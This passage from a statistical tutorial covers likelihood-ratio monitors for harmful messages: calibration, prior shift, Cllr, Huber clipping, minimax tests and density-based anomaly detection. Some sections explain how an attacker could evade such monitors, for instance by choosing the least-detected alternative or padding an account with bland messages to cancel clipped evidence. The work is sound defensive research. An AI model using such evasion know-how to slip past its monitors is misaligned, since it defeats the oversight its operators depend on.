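| Hinge | $\max(0,1-g)$ | $\max(0,1+g)$ | $+1$ or $-1$ | not recoverable |
| Error rate | 1 if $f<1/2$ | 1 if $f>1/2$ | anything on the right side of 1/2 | not recoverable |

Support vector machines use the hinge loss. For $g$ between $-1$ and $1$, its expected value is $\eta(1-g)+(1-\eta)(1+g)=1+(1-2\eta)g$. This is a straight line in $g$, so the minimum is at $+1$ if $\eta$ is above 1/2 and at $-1$ if it is below. A message that is harmful with probability 51% gets the same ideal output as one that is harmful with probability 99%. *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* says the hinge loss "is indifferent to distinct values of the class probability", and *Consistency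 and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) confirms that no transformation can recover the probability from the output. Support vector machines trained on real data do give graded outputs, but the loss doesn't make them track the ratio. Squaring the hinge loss fixes this, since the best output is then $2\eta-1$.

All strictly proper losses lead to the same ratio with unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, but they can behave differently in practice. In *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*, Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023) trained networks to tell $N(0.1,1)$ from $N(-0.1,1)$, where the true ratio is usually close to 1. With a million examples, the mean absolute error of the estimated ratio was about 0.008 for both cross-entropy and squared error, 0.015 for the maximum likelihood classifier loss and 0.025 for the square root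 loss. The networks trained with the last two losses output the ratio directly, through a function that sets negative values to zero. When they output the logarithm of the ratio instead, their errors fell to about 0.008. In this experiment, working on a log scale mattered more than the choice of loss.

*Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) points out that the usual losses, including cross-entropy, give more weight to errors in small ratios than to errors in large ones. It characterises all the losses that correspond to a chosen weighting and designs some that give more weight to errors in large ratios. In tests on three collections of text, image and sensor data, reweighting examples with the new losses improved model selection on two or three of the collections, depending on the selection method. The tests covered adapting models to new data, so they don't show that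 the losses would improve a detector.

### Estimating a density ratio from samples

Learning $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ from samples without modelling either density separately is called *density ratio estimation*. The classifier method follows directly from the logit identity. Train a classifier on $n_1$ harmful and $n_0$ benign examples, and compute

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\approx\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}\times\frac{n_0}{n_1}.$$

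Physicists use this method because their simulators can generate collisions but can't compute how probable a given collision is. In *Discriminative versus Generative Approaches to Simulation-based Inference*, Sluijter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025) compared the method with networks that model each density separately, using artificial Gaussian data and simulated Higgs boson events. In the settings they tried, the classifiers gave more accurate or more precise estimates. Results from both methods varied so much between training runs that the researchers recommend measures such as averaging several networks.

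A classifier that hasn't learned the right probabilities may still be usable for recovering the likelihood ratio. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2016) prove in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* that the classifier's score only needs to be a one-to-one function of the ratio. All observations with the same score then have the same ratio, so the ratio for the score equals the ratio for the original data, however many dimensions those data have.

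To estimate likelihood ratios from a classifier's scores, the developer runs the trained classifier on fresh labelled examples and compares how often each class gets each score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 harmful examples and 50 of 10,000 benign ones score between 0.8 and 0.9. The likelihood ratio for that range is $0.2/0.005=40$, an LLR of 3.7, even if the scores themselves are not accurate probabilities. Statisticians call this step *calibration*. If higher scores correspond to higher ratios, the developer can use isotonic regression instead of a histogram. It fits the best non-decreasing function from scores to probabilities.

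If the classifier gives the same score to observations with different ratios, calibration can't separate them. The calibrated number is still the correct LLR for the score, so Cranmer and colleagues say a test that uses it loses power but remains valid. This suits physicists, who worry more about a false discovery than about a slightly insensitive search.

### Changing the prior

Harmful examples usually make up a much larger share of the training set than of real traffic, because a classifier needs enough of them to learn from. Suppose 10% of training examples are harmful, but only one in 10,000 deployed messages is. The prior log odds are $\log(0.1/0.9)=-2.2$ in training and $\log(0.0001/0.9999)=-9.2$ in deployment. The LLR is the same in both, so every logit must fall by about 7.0.

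If the classifier gives a message a 99% probability of being harmful, its logit is 4.6. The correction lowers the logit to $-2.4$ and the probability to 8%. An operator who trusted the 99% would expect one false alarm in a hundred such messages, but about 92 would be benign. For the corrected probability to reach 50%, the classifier's original output would have to be 99.91%.

The correction assumes that only the mix of classes has changed, while harmful messages still follow $p_1$ and benign ones $p_0$. If a developer collects benign examples only from messages that a keyword filter has flagged, the classifier learns how harmful messages differ from suspicious-looking benign ones. Adding a constant to its logits cannot turn them into LLRs for ordinary traffic. A constant also cannot correct the logits if people change how they write harmful messages once the monitor is in use.

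### When a distorted ratio is good enough

Real classifiers often rank observations well but exaggerate or understate the strength of the evidence. If the reported value is an increasing function of the true LLR, the ROC curve stays the same. An operator who sets the threshold by testing the monitor on benign messages therefore gets the same detection rate, at a given false positive rate, as with the true LLR.

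The distortion does matter if the operator computes the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. In the earlier case, one message in 1,000 is harmful, a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and the Bayes threshold is 2.30. The table shows what happens when the operator applies this threshold to a distorted LLR. The last column gives the expected harm from errors per 1,000 messages, in units of one false alarm.

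| What the monitor reports | FPR | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true LLR | 0.05% | 9.7% | 91 |
| The true LLR | 1.6% | 44% | 72 |
| Twice the true LLR | 5.8% | 66% | 91 |
| Four times the true LLR | 9.9% | 76% | 123 |

Flagging nothing would give a loss of 100, so the monitor that outputs four times the true LLR is worse than no monitor, even though it has the same ROC curve as the monitor that outputs the correct LLR.

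Distortion can also change the order of summed LLRs, although multiplying every LLR by the same positive constant does not. Suppose a monitor reports $3\tanh(\text{LLR}/3)$, which is nearly right for weak evidence and levels off at 3 for strong evidence. One account sends three messages with true LLRs of 6, −1 and −1, and another sends three with LLRs of 1. The true totals are 4 and 3, so the first account is more suspicious, but the reported totals are about 1.0 and 2.9, which reverses the ranking. Developers therefore need calibrated values when they add up learned ratios over the steps of an AI agent's work, or combine an activation probe with a guard model (a language model trained to classify messages).

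Averaging calibrated probabilities can give a probability that isn't calibrated. Suppose half of all messages are harmful, and two monitors, independent under each hypothesis, both give a message a calibrated 90% probability of being harmful. Each contributes an LLR of 2.2, so the combined probability is 98.8%, but the average is still 90%. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that combining calibrated classifiers generally gives an output that isn't calibrated. One remedy is to fit a logistic regression with the individual LLRs as inputs. *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines* (2020) did this to combine the judgments of human listeners with those of a speaker recognition system. If two sources provide overlapping information, the regression can give them less weight.

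### The likelihood-ratio cost

Forensic scientists and speaker recognition researchers often have to report the likelihood ratio itself, because the decision and the prior belong to someone else, such as a court. In 2012 the speaker recognition evaluations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology stopped requiring yes-or-no decisions and asked for likelihood ratios instead, according to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013). To judge such systems, researchers use the *likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced in 2006. If a system reports the ratio $r_i$ for test case $i$, then

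$$C_{\text{llr}}=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\in H_1}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{r_i}\right)+\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\in H_0}\log_2(1+r_i)\right].$$

In speaker recognition, $H_1$ is that two recordings come from the same speaker. With even prior odds, a ratio of $r$ implies a probability of $r/(1+r)$ for $H_1$, and the negative logarithm of this is $\log(1+1/r)$. So Cllr is cross-entropy loss in bits, with both classes weighted equally. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1, and a perfect system has a Cllr of 0. For a pair from the same speaker, reporting a ratio of 100 adds 0.01 bits to the sum for that class, while reporting 1/100 adds 6.7 bits.

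Cllr is the sum of a discrimination loss and a calibration loss. To separate them, researchers use the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to find the non-decreasing function of the reported ratios that minimizes Cllr. This minimum is the discrimination loss, and the rest of the original Cllr is the calibration loss. Because the algorithm fits the function to the test labels, the discrimination loss is a best case. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) describes this procedure and warns that a system with very good discrimination can still have a high Cllr if its calibration is bad.

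In the running example, the true LLR has a Cllr of 0.51, all of it discrimination loss. Reporting twice the true LLR raises the Cllr to 0.62, and reporting four times the true LLR raises it to 1.03, which is worse than always reporting a ratio of 1. Both increases are entirely calibration loss.

Ferrer and Ramos argue that developers should use calibration loss only to check whether a system needs recalibrating. To choose between systems, they recommend a strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy, because a badly calibrated system with good discrimination can be more useful than a well-calibrated one with poor discrimination. Many machine learning researchers instead report accuracy and the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If one system has better calibration and the other has better accuracy, developers can't tell from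 these two numbers which to use.

Cllr weights the classes equally, which suits a court that wants to start from even odds but can mislead an operator looking for rare events. Gherardi (2023) shows this in *Interpreting the Likelihood Ratio Cost* with a simulation in which one case in 1,000 is positive. Positive cases follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and negative cases follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. The true LLR is quadratic, but he fitted a straight line to it, once by minimising Cllr and once by minimising ordinary cross-entropy.

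| Method | Error rate, balanced classes | Error rate, 1 in 1,000 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted by Cllr | 16.6% | 0.099% |
| Line fitted by cross-entropy | 18.5% | 0.064% |
| True LLR | 14.0% | 0.052% |

With rare positives, the line fitted by Cllr is hardly better than never flagging anything, which has an error rate of 0.1%. If the model could represent the true LLR, both methods would find it with enough data. But a straight line can't fit everywhere, so the mix of classes determines where it fits well. One can also compute Cllr with a different prior, and *A Speaker Verification Backend* reports it for a prior of 1% as well as 50%.

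### Transformers that infer the ratio from examples

The logit identity describes the output of an ideal classifier, but a trained network may not reach it. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) tested whether one does, using problems with a known LLR. They used cross-entropy loss to train small, two-layer transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each input contained 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions and one unlabelled point to classify. The distributions changed from one input to the next, so the network couldn't memorise a single rule. It had to work out the right comparison from the 32 examples without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Chaudhry and Gadkari compared the networks with an oracle that computed the exact LLR from the true parameters.

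In the variance task, both classes had mean zero but different standard deviations, each drawn at random between 0.5 and 3, so the LLR depends only on the point's squared distance from the origin. In the mean task, both classes had standard deviation 1 and their means lay at distance 1 on either side of a randomly shifted centre, so the network had to estimate both the centre and the direction of the difference between the means.

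| Task | Network accuracy | Oracle accuracy | Linear correlation of logit with LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 83.0% | 84.0% | 0.60 |
| Mean | 78.3% | 84.6% | 0.86 |
| Mean, with shifts three times as large as in training | 64.7% | not reported | 0.57 |

In the variance task, the network ranked points almost exactly as the true LLR did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The linear correlation was much lower because the logits levelled off where the evidence was strong. Cross-entropy loss probably explains the levelling off. If the standard deviations are 0.5 and 3, a typical point from the wider distribution has an LLR of around 250 nats in favour of that distribution. A logit of 10 already makes the loss less than 0.0001, so raising it further barely reduces the loss. The logits therefore become more distorted as the evidence gets stronger, which is harmless when classifying one point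 but would matter to anyone who added them up.

In the mean task, the network was close to the best accuracy that its examples allowed. It scored about 6 points below the oracle, but the oracle knew the true means, while the network had to estimate them from about 16 examples of each class. A simple calculation gives an accuracy of about 79% for the exact formula when the means are estimated from that many examples. Chaudhry and Gadkari instead read the gap as a sign that the network only approximates the right calculation.

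The test with larger shifts is better evidence of an approximation. Moving both classes by the same amount doesn't make them harder to tell apart, and the formula with estimated means would still work just as well. The network's accuracy fell to 64.7%, so what it had learned worked well only for shifts of the size in its training data. Chaudhry and Gadkari caution that their networks were tiny and their data Gaussian, and that large language models may behave differently.

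### Well-separated classes and the tails

When the classes are very different, classification is easier but the ratio is harder to estimate. Researchers call this difficulty the *density chasm*. Suppose benign scores follow $N(0,1)$ and harmful ones $N(8,1)$, so that the LLR is $8x-32$. In a sample of 1,000 from each class, the highest benign score will be around 3.2 and the lowest harmful one around 4.8. Any logit that crosses zero steeply enough in this gap has almost no loss. At a score of 8, where the true LLR is 32, a classifier that outputs 16 has a loss of about a ten-millionth of a nat. The learned slope therefore depends on details such as when training stops. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses the same pair of distributions and reports that estimated ratios can fall far below the true ones even for one-dimensional normal distributions.

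The error has little effect on sorting messages from these two classes, because almost every message is easy to classify. It matters when the operator needs the size of the LLR, either to allow for a very low base rate or to add up evidence.

One remedy is to place intermediate distributions between the original two and train a classifier for each neighbouring pair. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) uses this "telescoping" approach and explains that the full ratio is the product of the ratios between neighbours. The LLRs therefore add up. In the example, the intermediate distributions could be normal distributions centred at 2, 4 and 6. The four LLRs are then $2x-2$, $2x-6$, $2x-10$ and $2x-14$, and their sum is $8x-32$. Each pair is as manageable to classify as the running example.

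The bridge can also be continuous. If $p_t$ changes smoothly from $p_0$ at $t=0$ to $p_1$ at $t=1$, then

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt,$$

and a network can learn the rate of change inside the integral. Computing the integral for each observation is slow, so recent work looks for shortcuts. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) trains a network to estimate the change over a whole interval of $t$, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the integral in a single step.

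Bridges make training easier, but evaluating the ratio at a score of 8 still requires applying the classifier for the distributions at 0 and 2 to a score that almost never appeared in its training data. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, point out this problem and prove a related limit on estimating the *average* LLR over a third distribution, such as this month's traffic, from $N$ samples of it. Even if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are known perfectly, any confidence interval that is valid for all possible traffic will usually be at least $2S/N$ wide, where $S$ is the average of the two KL divergences between $p_0$ and $p_1$. This is because a small share of the traffic might be of a kind missing from the sample, with an extreme LLR. In the example $S$ is 32, so with 100 samples the interval is usually at least 0.64 nats wide. Amalanshu and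 colleagues regard this bound as weak, and real intervals may be much wider. They propose including samples from the third distribution in training, which reduced the error on several benchmarks.

Another approach is to estimate a bounded quantity. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models* divides $p_1$ by the average of $p_0$ and $p_1$, so the result is never above 2. This makes training more stable and preserves the order of the ratios. But ratios of 100 and 10,000 become 1.980 and 1.9998, so an operator who needs to tell them apart has to estimate the bounded quantity extremely accurately.

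Estimates are also poor in the tails of distributions that overlap well. In the experiment by Rizvi and colleagues, the largest errors came from scores far outside the bulk of the training data, where the networks had to extrapolate. A low false positive rate puts the threshold in this tail of the benign distribution. If a range of scores contains 10% of harmful messages and has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, it contains 0.01% of benign ones. A test set of 10,000 benign messages will include one message in that range on average, which is too few to check whether the ratio is 1,000 or 300.

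## When the alternative is vague, hostile or unknown

The Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes one known distribution under $H_1$, which operators seldom have. Harmful messages may come from many distributions, the people who write them may be trying to evade the monitor, or the operator may have no examples yet.

### One test for a whole family

In the running example, the same cut-off is best whatever positive mean the harmful scores have, because the LLR always rises with the score.

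The general condition is a *monotone likelihood ratio*. A family of distributions $p_\theta$ has one in a statistic $T(x)$ if, for any $\theta'<\theta''$, the ratio $p_{\theta''}(x)/p_{\theta'}(x)$ is a non-decreasing function of $T(x)$. Let $H_0$ be the hypothesis that $\theta\le\theta_0$ and $H_1$ the hypothesis that $\theta>\theta_0$, and let $c$ be a cut-off that $T$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$ when $\theta=\theta_0$. By the *Karlin–Rubin theorem*, flagging $x$ when $T(x)>c$ gives the highest recall for every $\theta$ in $H_1$, among all rules whose false positive rate is at most $\alpha$ for every $\theta$ in $H_0$. Statisticians call such a test *uniformly most powerful*.

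The proof first applies the lemma to $\theta_0$ and any $\theta_1>\theta_0$. Since the ratio never falls as $T$ rises, flagging high values of $T$ is a likelihood ratio test of $\theta_0$ against $\theta_1$, so no rule with the same false positive rate has higher recall. The cut-off depends only on $\theta_0$, so the same rule is best for every $\theta_1$. The lemma also implies that a likelihood ratio test has at least as much recall as flagging the same share of observations at random, so its recall is at least its false positive rate. Applying this to any pair $\theta'<\theta''$ shows that the rule flags at least as often under $\theta''$ as under $\theta'$. Within $H_0$, the false positive rate is therefore highest at $\theta_0$, where we set it to $\alpha$.

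Many common one-parameter families meet the condition, including binomial and Poisson counts. If an operator counts how many of an account's 20 messages contain a certain phrase, flagging accounts with high counts is the best rule for detecting any higher-than-normal rate of the phrase.

When distributions have heavy tails, the likelihood ratio does not always rise with the score. Suppose benign scores follow a Cauchy distribution centred at 0 and harmful scores follow one centred at 2. The likelihood ratio is $(1+x^2)/(1+(x-2)^2)$, which peaks at 5.8 for a score of 2.4 and then falls back towards 1. A score of 100 has a ratio of only 1.04, because both distributions produce such outliers about equally often. The best rule with a low false positive rate flags a band of scores around the peak. The band moves if the harmful distribution has a different centre, so no rule is best against every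 centre.

### Fitted and averaged ratios

A uniformly most powerful test usually doesn't exist when the family has several parameters or when the parameter may lie on either side of $\theta_0$. Statisticians then mostly use one of two substitutes. The *generalised likelihood ratio* uses whichever member of $H_1$ fits the observation best, and the *mixture ratio* averages over the members with weights $w(\theta)$ chosen in advance:

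$$\frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\int p_\theta(x)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta}{p_0(x)}.$$

(If $H_0$ is composite too, the denominator also becomes a maximum or an average.)

Suppose harmful scores have a mean of either +2 or −2. The generalised ratio is $e^{2|x|-2}$, so it depends only on how far the score $x$ is from zero. For the mixture, suppose the operator thinks +2 is nine times as probable as −2. The table compares three rules, each with a false positive rate of 1%.

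| Rule | Scores flagged | Recall if mean is +2 | Recall if mean is −2 | Average, weighted 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the mean is +2 | above 2.33 | 37.2% | almost 0 | 33.5% |
| Generalised ratio | above 2.58 or below −2.58 | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Mixture ratio | above 2.34 or below −3.44 | 36.8% | 7.5% | 33.9% |

The mixture always has the highest weighted average recall, because averaging the members of $H_1$ with the same weights produces a single distribution, to which the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies. Recall against that distribution equals the weighted average recall.

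If an opponent chooses the mean after studying the rule, the operator should maximise the worst-case recall rather than the average. Against the rule for the 9-to-1 mixture, the opponent would choose −2 and get past the monitor more than 92% of the time. Equal weights give the same symmetric rule as the generalised ratio does here, with a recall of 28.2% at either mean. No other rule with the same false positive rate has a better worst case, because the equally weighted average of its two recalls is at most 28.2%, and the lower recall can't exceed the average. Statisticians call these weights *least favourable* because they make the operator's problem as hard as possible.

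The generalised ratio does not always have this guarantee, and it can do worse than random flagging. Suppose a monitor logs one event code per session, and each attacker uses one of 100 tools. In benign sessions, code R appears 1% of the time and each tool's own code appears 0.01% of the time. In an attack, R appears 20% of the time and the code of the tool in use appears 0.5% of the time. The generalised ratio is 50 for a tool's code and 20 for R, so an operator who can flag 1% of benign sessions flags all 100 tool codes and catches 0.5% of attacks. Flagging sessions at random would catch 1%. An equal-weight mixture gives each tool code a ratio of only 0.5, because any one tool is rarely the one in use. An operator using the mixture therefore flags R and catches 20% of attacks.

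Fitting works better when the family is smooth and there is plenty of data, because the best-fitting member is then close to the true one. But the generalised ratio still can't be read on the same scale as an LLR. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that, under $H_0$, twice its logarithm approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are fitted parameters. With 100 fitted parameters, the ratio therefore favours $H_1$ by about 50 nats on average when $H_0$ is true. A 1% false positive rate requires a threshold of 3.3 nats with one fitted parameter, 11.6 with ten and 67.9 with a hundred.

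The mixture ratio doesn't have this problem. It compares two simple hypotheses, so the $1/k$ bound on misleading ratios still applies. It can also favour $H_0$. If the mean under $H_1$ is unknown and has a $N(0,4)$ prior, a score of 0 gives a mixture LLR of −0.8, while the fitted LLR can't go below zero because the family includes means arbitrarily close to 0. A score of 3 gives 2.8 nats for the mixture and 4.5 for the fitted ratio. The same averaging works for unknown event rates in data that arrive over time, but in either case the operator has to choose the weights.

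### Clipping the ratio

An opponent may also be able to corrupt some of the data. Huber (1965) pointed out in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* that a single likelihood ratio close to zero or infinity can outweigh all the others in the product. In the running example, suppose a harmful account sends eight messages that each score 2. Each has an LLR of 2 nats, for a total of 16. The account then sends one extremely bland message that scores −8 and has an LLR of −18, which brings the total to −2 and makes the account look benign. Similarly, a software fault that logged a score of 10 for one message could make a benign account look harmful.

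Huber wanted a test in which a few bad observations could never override the majority. His solution limits each factor to a fixed range before multiplying:

$$\pi(x)=\max\!\Big(c',\,\min\!\Big(c'',\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\Big)\Big).$$

The clipped ratio is the exact answer to a well-defined problem. Suppose each observation comes from the assumed distribution with probability $1-\epsilon$, and otherwise from any distribution at all. $H_0$ then contains every distribution of the form $(1-\epsilon)p_0+\epsilon h$, where $h$ is arbitrary, and $H_1$ contains the same kind of neighbourhood around $p_1$. From each neighbourhood, Huber selected one distribution. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, restate their densities, which are equivalent to

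$$q_0=(1-\epsilon)\max\!\Big(p_0,\frac{p_1}{c''}\Big),\qquad q_1=(1-\epsilon)\max\big(p_1,\,c'p_0\big).$$

The constants $c'$ and $c''$ are the values that make $q_0$ and $q_1$ each integrate to one. In $q_0$, the opponent uses the corrupted share to add benign messages with suspicious scores, just enough that no score has a ratio above $c''$. In $q_1$, the opponent adds harmful messages with benign-looking scores until no score has a ratio below $c'$. Dividing $q_1$ by $q_0$ gives the clipped ratio $\pi(x)$.

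The pair $q_0$ and $q_1$ is called the *least favourable pair*. A corrupted benign message can score at most the upper limit, and under $q_0$ every corrupted message scores exactly that. So no distribution in the neighbourhood of $p_0$ gives the clipped test a higher false positive rate than $q_0$, and by the same argument none around $p_1$ gives it a higher miss rate than $q_1$. The clipped test is also the likelihood ratio test between $q_0$ and $q_1$, so by the lemma no other test does better against that pair. The clipped test therefore has the best achievable worst case, and statisticians call such a test *minimax*.

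For the running example, solving the two equations gives these limits:

| Share of messages that may be corrupt | Largest LLR from one message | Scores affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none |
| 1% | ±2.94 nats | below −0.47 or above 2.47 |
| 5% | ±1.89 nats | below 0.05 or above 1.95 |
| 10% | ±1.38 nats | below 0.31 or above 1.69 |

With the 5% limits, the eight suspicious messages together add 15.2 nats and the bland one subtracts only 1.9, so the total of 13.3 still strongly favours harm.

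When nobody is interfering, clipping with the 5% limits lowers the average evidence per harmful message from 2 nats to 1.17. If an opponent corrupts 5% of the messages in the most damaging way, the average falls only to 1.01, so evidence still accumulates. Without clipping, the opponent could make the average as low as they liked.

The limits tighten as $\epsilon$ grows and reach zero when $\epsilon$ is about 41%. At that point the two neighbourhoods overlap, so the same distribution could be benign or harmful and no test can separate them. In a monitor, clipping limits the influence of each message but not the number of messages an account can send, so an attacker who sends one very bland message for every harmful one can cancel the clipped evidence completely.

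The operator also has to know $\epsilon$ to set the limits. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) objects that nobody can estimate $\epsilon$ if the corrupting distribution could be anything. The paper replaces the product with a sum of yes-or-no indicators, one per data point. In the running example, such a test might count the messages that score above 1. It would discard much of the evidence in clean data, but it wouldn't need a value for $\epsilon$.

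Least favourable pairs don't exist for every kind of uncertainty. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), they exist for Huber's contamination model and for neighbourhoods defined by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Saha and Ramdas extend Huber's approach to hypotheses that were composite before any corruption, and to opponents who choose each corruption after seeing the earlier data. They also explain how to choose the thresholds for a given false positive rate, which Huber's paper didn't. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the rate at which their test gains evidence approaches the best possible rate on clean data. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) looks for tests that adapt to the distribution actually present, since a minimax test is designed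 for the worst one even if it never occurs.

### When only normal behaviour is known

Huber's method still starts from some $p_1$. An operator who wants to catch new kinds of misuse may have plenty of ordinary traffic but no examples of that misuse. The obvious approach is to model $p_0$ and flag any observation that has low density under the model.

Flagging inputs with low density $p_0(x)$ is also a likelihood ratio test, with a uniform distribution as the implicit alternative. If $p_1(x)$ is a constant $u$, the ratio is $u/p_0(x)$, which is high when $p_0(x)$ is low. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) traces this interpretation to Christopher Bishop's 1994 work on novelty detection. But whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates. For example, a distribution that is uniform over message lengths isn't uniform over the logarithms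 of those lengths.

If $z=f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of $z$ is the density of $x$ divided by the Jacobian determinant $|J(x)|$, which measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Stretching lowers the density and compressing raises it, so a change of coordinates can reorder the observations. In a likelihood ratio the factor cancels:

$$\frac{p_1(x)/|J(x)|}{p_0(x)/|J(x)|}=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

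The effect on the density is large even in one dimension. Take the benign scores from $N(0,1)$ and flag the 5% with the lowest density:

| How the monitor reports the score | Scores $x$ flagged at 5% |
|---|---|
| $x$ | above 1.96 or below −1.96 |
| $e^x$ | above 1.65 or below −3.65 |
| $e^{-x}$ | above 3.65 or below −1.65 |
| as a percentile of benign scores | no ranking, since every density is 1 |

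Every row uses a perfect model of the same benign messages. The operator flags mainly high scores if the monitor reports $e^x$, and mainly low scores if it reports $e^{-x}$. But the LLR for $N(2,1)$ against $N(0,1)$ is $2x-2$ in all four rows.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous function that stays above some fixed positive value, there is a change of coordinates in which the density of every point equals that function. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the distribution as a whole. They also construct an image in which almost all pixels are nearly black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A density test flags only the grey pixels, although people would pick out the white ones as the anomalies. The white pixels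 occupy a small region of colour space and the black ones a region 1,000 times larger, so their densities are equal.

### High density in high dimensions

The highest-density point of a distribution can be an anomaly. Let normal data consist of 1,000 independent $N(0,1)$ measurements. The log density is $-\lVert x\rVert^2/2$ plus a constant, so it is highest at the origin. But $\lVert x\rVert^2$ has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45, so most samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 32 from the origin. Fewer than one sample in $10^{20}$ comes within a distance of 25, yet a density test would never flag the origin, because the log density there is about 500 nats higher than at a typical sample.

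Suppose anomalous data have the same mean as normal data but a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. Anomalous samples then lie closer to the origin, so their log density under the normal model is 95 nats *higher* on average. An anomalous sample has a lower density than a normal one in only about one pair in 2,000. The LLR averages +10 for anomalous samples and −12 for normal ones, so it separates the two groups almost perfectly. Both scores depend on $\lVert x\rVert^2$, but the LLR flags small values instead of large ones.

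A *typicality test* is meant to fix this by flagging log densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. It would catch both the origin and the samples with a standard deviation of 0.9. But a sample with one measurement of 31.6 and 999 zeros would pass, because it has the same density as a typical sample, even though normal data would essentially never produce it. Typicality also depends on the coordinates. After a transformation that makes the data uniform, every point has exactly the average log density, so no point fails the test.

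No rule can guarantee detection against every possible alternative, because $H_1$ might put all its probability on observations that the rule doesn't flag. An anomaly detector can work well only if its implicit alternative resembles the anomalies that actually occur.

### Foreign images that look more normal

Researchers ran into this problem when image models became good enough to estimate densities. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on one collection of images and tested it on another. The collections in the table are CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Results are in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 log density divided by the number of values in the image,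 so lower numbers mean higher density.

| Normal images | Foreign images | Model of normal images, tested on normal | Same model, tested on foreign | Model of foreign images, tested on foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.464 | 2.389 | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 | 1.262 |

The model's training data contained no house numbers, yet it gave them a higher density than new photographs of the kind it was trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 2,300 nats per image. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other types of model and with larger image collections. A model trained on house numbers, however, doesn't give photographs a higher density. For a simplified version of Glow, the team could explain the difference by the means and variances of the pixels, much as in the example with the standard deviation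 of 0.9.

In the last column, the model of house numbers gives images of house numbers a log-likelihood about 700 nats higher than the model of photographs does. This suggests that someone who knew what kind of foreign image to expect could easily identify it with a likelihood ratio of the two models.

Researchers still disagree about why the reversal happens. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews three explanations: high-density regions can lie outside the shell where most samples fall, the models may estimate the densities badly, and low-level features that many image collections share may dominate the density. The second explanation is plausible if photographs and house numbers never overlap, because a perfect model of photographs would then give every house number a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the images makes the distributions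 overlap everywhere. Both positions can hold, because poor estimates may have caused the 2018 result even though perfect ones wouldn't guarantee detection. The reversal also isn't universal, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it is rare in tabular data.

### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same problem in DNA when they tried to recognise sequences from bacteria that were unknown when the model was trained. The density depended heavily on a sequence's share of the bases G and C, which carries little information about whether the species is new. In images, the density depended mostly on the number of blank pixels, with a correlation of 0.85.

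To solve this, they trained a second model on corrupted copies of the normal data. They replaced pixels or DNA bases at random, usually with a probability of 10% to 20% each, which destroys the detailed structure but preserves overall properties such as the amount of blank background. They then divided the density from the normal model by the density from this *background model*, so low ratios are suspicious. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

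| Normal data | Foreign data | Density alone | Ratio to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The improvement was modest on the DNA data, the most realistic test. At 80% recall, the false positive rate fell from 66% to 47%. The method also needed some knowledge of outliers, because Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate using outliers from other sources. They found that simulated outliers could be used instead.

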